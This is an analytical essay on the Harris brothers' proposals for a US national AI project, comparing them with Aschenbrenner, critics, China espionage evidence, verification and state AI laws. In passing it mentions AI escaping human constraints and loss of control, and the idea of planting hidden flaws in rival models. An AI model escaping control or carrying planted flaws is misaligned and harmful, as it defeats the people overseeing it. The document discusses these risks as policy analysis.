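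In "The Project", a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner predicted that the United States would have a government AI project in some form by 2027 or 2028, whichever administration was in office. He expected the leading labs to merge more or less voluntarily and to work with the government much as Boeing works with the Pentagon. He gave four main reasons for government involvement: keeping secrets from China, handling the safety problems, putting superintelligence under a proper chain of command, and stabilising the world while AI transformed military power. The Harrises built their report around the first three. They mostly tried to work out how to organise such a project, which Aschenbrenner had complained that scarcely anyone had done.

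He also argued that plans to license frontier AI, though well meant, rested on a "category error", because no government would leave a technology this powerful to startups. Regulation might be enough if AI developed slowly, he wrote. But once AI was automating its own research, the situation would change every week, and officials would have to make hard decisions on ambiguous evidence, which would be more like fighting a war than writing safety standards. The Harrises read the essay closely and cited it several times, so they surely knew this argument, but they neither endorsed nor answered it.

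The essay explains only part of the change. While the brothers were researching the 2024 plan, a lab employee took Jeremie aside during a tour and urged him to recommend nationalising frontier AI research. The Harrises wrote that others were already saying the same, almost a year before Aschenbrenner made the idea widely known. The brothers considered nationalisation extreme at the time and left it out of the plan. They and Aschenbrenner also drew on some of the same circles in San Francisco, so not every similarity between them comes from borrowing.

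Aschenbrenner called the project inevitable and the only sane option, while the Harrises left open whether the country should start one. He also wanted an alliance of democracies to develop superintelligence together and share its peaceful benefits with countries that agreed not to build their own, as the nuclear powers had done with atomic energy. In that respect, Situational Awareness is closer to the 2024 plan than the Harrises' later report is.

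### The Commission and the election

The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress on China, published its annual report on November 19, 2024. The first of its 32 recommendations was a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI, MeriTalk reported. The Washington Times (2024) described the aim as AI that surpassed anything China had created. The Harrises had by then been working for at least five months and were already visiting data centres, so the Commission cannot have given them the subject, but it did make the subject more respectable. They cited the recommendation on the first page of their summary as a sign that calls for government involvement were growing.

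Donald Trump's election that month also came too late to explain the choice of subject, but it could have affected how they presented it, since they were still adding material in 2025. Jeremie told Labenz that the new administration valued people who build things much more than regulatory caution, and that the anxious tone of many AI policy advocates had put such people off. He thought this was easy to foresee. He was criticizing other people's tactics, and did not say that he and his brother had adjusted their own recommendations.

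The Harrises did, however, speak to dozens of congressional offices to learn which ideas were politically possible and how far opinion would have to move. A report that stressed American strength, competition with China and faster construction was likely to be better received in Washington in 2025 than a proposal for a new regulator, so some tailoring is plausible. But the brothers had their own reasons for most of what they wrote about security, and had been warning about it since before the election.

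### How much did they change their minds?

Much of the evidence fits the view that the Harrises moved on to another part of the same problem. In both 2024 and 2025, they wanted better security at the labs, tighter export controls and public money for safety research. None of the measures in the 2025 report would prevent Congress from also licensing AI companies.

The case for a real change is stronger on China. In 2024 Gladstone wanted the United States to lead an international effort that might prevent an arms race, but in 2025 it accepted the race as a fact and wanted the United States to slow China down. International agreement, the final stage of the 2024 plan, had become unlikely and depended on chips that nobody had yet built. Gladstone described its work in similar terms on another podcast, Limitless' *U.S. vs China's Race to Superintelligence*, and argued there that export controls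 alone would not be enough.

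## How critics read the 2025 position, and where the disagreement lies

Few people have publicly responded to the 2025 report at length. Nathan Labenz, who interviewed the brothers on The Cognitive Revolution, gave the fullest response. He thought a secure project would mean closing a huge number of vulnerabilities, compromising core American values and giving a few people a great deal of power, and he saw that as reason enough not to start one. He preferred to try to rebuild trust with China, even if the chances were poor, because people "have far more in common with the Chinese than we do with the AIs". He acknowledged that this might be naive and that others would read the report as a blueprint for winning the race.

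The brothers reply that most of their measures are worth taking with or without a project. That is a good answer for locks, spare parts and software flaws. It is weaker for the measures that troubled Labenz most, such as moving researchers to remote sites and inspecting their phones, because those are hard to imagine at an ordinary company.

Other responses are brief or narrow. OpenAI and Greg Allen commented to Perrigo only on security. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) cites the report in passing, as one of several works suggesting that the government and AI companies may grow closer. The best-known discussion of Gladstone on LessWrong, Mowshowitz's *On the Gladstone Report*, deals with the 2024 plan. No prominent reply has come from China specialists, or from the civil liberties and Asian American groups with the most reason to object to the passage on ethnicity. Those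 groups could cite as a precedent the China Initiative, a programme of espionage prosecutions that the Justice Department ended in 2022 after complaints that it cast suspicion on people because of their ancestry.

### The wider case against a national project

Critics have written much more about national projects in general, and some wrote before the Harrises published. In March 2025 Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, released *Superintelligence Strategy*. They warned against a "Manhattan Project"-style push, as Semafor reported in *Tech leaders warn against ‘Manhattan Project’ race for AI superintelligence* (2025). They expected any country that saw a rival nearing dominance to sabotage the rival's AI projects, and called the resulting standoff mutual assured AI malfunction.

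Edouard Harris admired the paper but relayed an objection from his intelligence contacts. The standoff requires security that keeps out criminals and terrorists but still lets other states break in. Groups that work for a state have nearly all of its tools, so there may be no level of security that stops them without also stopping the state.

Katzke and Futerman (2025), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argued that the main assumption behind racing is also a reason not to race. People who want to race usually assume that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage. If so, losing control of it would be as bad as possible, because the AI could overwhelm any army. The paper argued that the assumption also makes losing control more likely, though it took no position on how likely that is. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, also judged the race by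 national self-interest, and argued that it faces severe problems even by that standard.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) judges that a US national project is unlikely to succeed and likely to make China race harder or threaten sabotage. It also leaves open what plan would let a project either build a safe system or notice in time that its strategy was too dangerous, a question the Harrises only partly answered. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) considers development under direct government control, which is more centralised than the partnership the Harrises favoured, and warns that a careless project could be worse than leaving the work to private companies.

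The AI Futures Project, a non-profit research group, offered the fullest alternative proposal in July 2026. According to Axios' *First look*, the group wants to delay superintelligence until 2040 through a verified slowdown between the United States and China, while several companies in several countries advance slowly. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the proposal's six authors, said AI companies should be open about "everything but the model weights" so that outsiders can check their work.

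The Harrises strongly disagree, because they think a ten-minute explanation of an algorithm can be worth billions of dollars. Openness would also make the slowdown harder to police, because published methods would let anyone outside the agreement do more with fewer chips. But secrecy would leave outsiders unable to tell whether a lab was being careful.

### How far China has got into the labs

Harris and Harris went beyond saying that Chinese spies could get into the labs and made two claims that readers cannot check. They wrote that, according to insiders, states were regularly stealing the weights of leading models. They also wrote that a former senior intelligence official told them China had obtained unpublished Google research and made it available to university students.

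The public record supports a more modest claim. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, cites the conviction of the former Google engineer for economic espionage and theft of AI secrets. He mostly took information about the chips and software of Google's AI data centres, and did not take a finished model. The brothers' other public examples include Chinese hackers who sent deceptive emails to OpenAI staff and others who obtained a Microsoft encryption key. None of these cases shows that China has a frontier lab's weights.

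Copying a model through its public service is better documented than stealing its weights. In February 2026 Anthropic reported that three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, which they could use to train their own models. A company that already had Claude's weights would have little need to do this. But spies may not share everything they steal with commercial firms, so the copying is only weak evidence that the weights are safe.

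An intrusion at Anthropic in October 2026 is similarly ambiguous. As eSecurity Planet reported that month, researchers at the security startup Cathedral said their AI agents had entered Anthropic's business systems through third-party software in under twelve hours and reached salary records and internal messages. Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion that exposed some customer details, but said the intruders had not reached model weights, source code or conversations. The most valuable files were apparently better protected than the rest. Still, a startup is much less capable than a state, and researchers might explain a useful algorithm to each other in internal messages.

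Independent research supports the view that defences are inadequate. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, concluded in *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* that the new data centres are not on track to withstand advanced state attackers. It also found that security features are cheaper to include from the start and sometimes impossible to add later. The Harrises' own specialists had told them the same.

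All this makes successful theft likely but doesn't show that it has already happened everywhere. A former OpenAI researcher told the brothers that one colleague thought China had probably stolen nothing, because no comparable open model had come out of China. Jeremie correctly pointed out that a thief need not publish what it steals, but by the same reasoning, almost nothing an outsider could observe would count against the brothers' claim. Intelligence agencies could settle much of the matter by telling the relevant congressional committees what they have found on Chinese systems, and requiring labs to report intrusions would help with the rest.

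Even if penetration were complete, the Harrises' slogan about having no lead to lose would fit algorithms and weights much better than hardware. In a footnote, they conceded that a country whose weights had been stolen could stay ahead if it had more chips to run the model on. They also cited the head of DeepSeek, who said that American controls on AI chips were the main limit on Chinese progress.

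### Whether anyone could check a deal with China

The Harrises rejected any agreement that depends on trust, and repeated their reasons in The Trajectory's interview *What Makes US-China Alignment Around AGI So Hard*. Many supporters of a slowdown would also reject such an agreement, but they disagree with the brothers about how soon verification could work and whether Beijing might want it.

Edouard told Labenz that anyone cheating would have to break open about a million sealed chip enclosures to gain a useful amount of computing power. That ought to favour the inspectors, but he still had doubts about the hardware. Jeremie added that American intelligence on Chinese AI was terrible. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, who oppose racing, acknowledged the related difficulty that AI is much harder to count than planes or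 missiles.

One of the Harrises' own findings supports the opposite view. Everyone they consulted agreed that the United States could not hide a superintelligence data centre from China, because it would use so much energy. Splitting it between several sites would not help, since the links between them would be too vulnerable. China would presumably find it just as hard to hide a site of that size from American satellites. Each side could therefore check a limit on very large data centres without new chips, at least while frontier models need data centres that large. The sealed hardware is supposed to let each side check what a permitted data centre is computing, which satellites cannot show.

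China's intentions are also hard to establish. The Harrises argued that Beijing was already racing, citing its investment plans and reports that DeepSeek had taken some employees' passports because they knew potential state secrets. Labenz suggested that China did not appear to be racing, since it was giving away its best models. Jeremie answered that the Communist Party must have approved the general policy of releasing them, and that outsiders did not know what else was on Chinese servers.

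Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum noted that America has no urgent need to race if China is not trying to build AGI quickly. When the congressional commission called for a Manhattan Project in 2024, *The Obsolete Newsletter* described the commission's evidence as "threadbare" in *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race*. As late as October 2026, Rendall and colleagues concluded that China did not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence.

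In November 2026 the Communist Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, published an essay on global AI governance warning that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, a China specialist at the Carnegie Endowment, called it the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. The essay makes it harder to argue that Chinese leaders don't take loss of control seriously, but it doesn't commit them to anything. The brothers would probably add that a government hoping to slow its rival might publish the same words.

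Both camps can agree on developing verification next, since the brothers want to fund this work despite their doubts. A RAND strategy paper, summarised by Clark (2026) in *Import AI 473*, also recommends building technology to verify possible agreements, as one way to keep America's options open. Once prototypes exist, skilled attackers could try to break them, and the two governments could test each other's willingness with a small step, such as declaring their largest data centres and admitting inspectors to one of them.

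### What a lead is worth

The Harrises' argument that a lead buys time for safety also appears in *The Free World Must Prevail*, another chapter of *Situational Awareness*, where Aschenbrenner feared that countries in a tight race would abandon caution. The brothers thought a lead would also help against misuse of AI and concentration of power. But they warned that if the United States came very close to superintelligence without the tools to control it, continuing could do more harm than good.

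Critics doubt that a country can build such a lead peacefully. Rendall and colleagues described three dangers in the attempt: the United States might lose, it might start a war, or everyone might lose control of the AI. Neither side would know exactly how strong the other was, and one might enter a crisis unaware that its systems were already compromised. Even an unfounded fear of a first strike could make leaders quicker to use their weapons.

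Patell and Guest studied how Washington might calm such fears by promising not to use powerful AI to threaten another country's survival. They identified two reasons Beijing might not believe the promise. A state with aggressive plans could make the same promise and break it once it had the AI, when the gains would far exceed any penalty. Leaders can also change their minds or be replaced, so sincere intentions today are weak evidence of later ones. They thought a promise might still work, because China would probably be unsure whether a decisive advantage was possible, and partial reassurance could be enough to prevent an attack.

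Parts of the Harrises' strategy would make that reassurance harder, because a Chinese official who read them would have reason to fear the project before it began. The Harrises wrote of a "possibly permanent" American advantage and suggested that the United States might disrupt China's AI programme by exploiting power struggles within the Chinese leadership. They also considered planting hidden flaws in Chinese models, but warned that this could cause a loss of control or runaway escalation.

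The brothers respond that private labs will provoke China anyway. Patell and Guest gave some evidence for this from research on AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind system that beat the best human players at Go. Chinese military researchers treated the company's success as a sign of American state power. Leaving development to companies may therefore not reassure Beijing much, although a project with an offensive arm would surely alarm it more.

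The brothers also differed somewhat in emphasis on the strategic value of superintelligence. Jeremie called it the decisive source of strategic advantage. Edouard said it was unclear whether it would give a country much advantage under current conditions, because something so much more intelligent than its makers would do "its own thing". If Edouard is right, finishing first brings little benefit until someone solves the control problem, and a lead is useful almost entirely for the time it provides.

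The brothers' main claim about security is also a reason for patience, because when an unsecured lab speeds up, both countries have less time. Taken literally, their plan to secure the labs before advancing further would have meant holding back frontier research for eighteen months to two years, the time one expert thought even level 4 security would take. If the labs had started when the report appeared, the wait might be ending now. The brothers did not call for a pause, and wrote elsewhere of an "imperative for speed", but someone who wanted a pause could use most of their argument.

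No past case shows whether a country with a long lead in AI would use it to work on safety. A government could make its promise to do so more believable by deciding in advance how many months of its lead it would give up for work on control, and by giving someone outside the project the power to enforce that decision.

### Whether Washington would regulate

Jeremie had forecast gridlock in Congress, but Edouard thought that frightening test results, or an attack with an openly available model that killed many people, might make lawmakers take the risks more seriously. The states have since acted without waiting for such results or such an attack.

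California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, report serious incidents within fifteen days and protect whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report incidents, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to a November 2026 summary by the news site The Paypers. California's law uses a compute threshold of 10^26 FLOP, the level at which Mowshowitz would in practice have started licensing, but developers who cross it only have to make disclosures and don't need permission to train. The whistleblower protection is closer to what the Harrises requested in 2025 than to the licences proposed in 2024.

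Federal action has relied mostly on voluntary commitments. On September 29, 2026, leading AI companies signed an accord with President Trump. Reuters reported in December that six of them had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Trump also appointed four officials to lead a Super Intelligence Force, which has no statutory authority (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*). Companies that break their promises therefore face far weaker consequences than the criminal penalties Gladstone had proposed.

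The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, comes close to licensing. Developers would have to submit advanced models to an Energy Department testing programme, and would pay at least $1 million a day for releasing a model without doing so. The department would also prepare options for dealing with superintelligence, including nationalisation, so the bill combines elements of both Gladstone positions. A draft from Anthropic that Politico published in October 2026 is much milder, and would let the government block a model only by proving to a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Jeremie was too pessimistic about regulation in general, but his forecast has held for the kind that he and his brother proposed in 2024. A federal law that let an agency refuse permission for a training run would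 prove him wrong.

The US government has not built the project the Harris brothers described. The closest effort is the Genesis Mission, which Trump launched by executive order in November 2025 and compared in urgency to the Manhattan Project. The Energy Department runs it, as the brothers had expected of any national effort, and works with private AI companies. But its purpose is to speed up scientific research by combining the national laboratories' supercomputers and data with AI. The frontier labs still train their own models in their own data centres, and the mission gives the department no authority to stop them.
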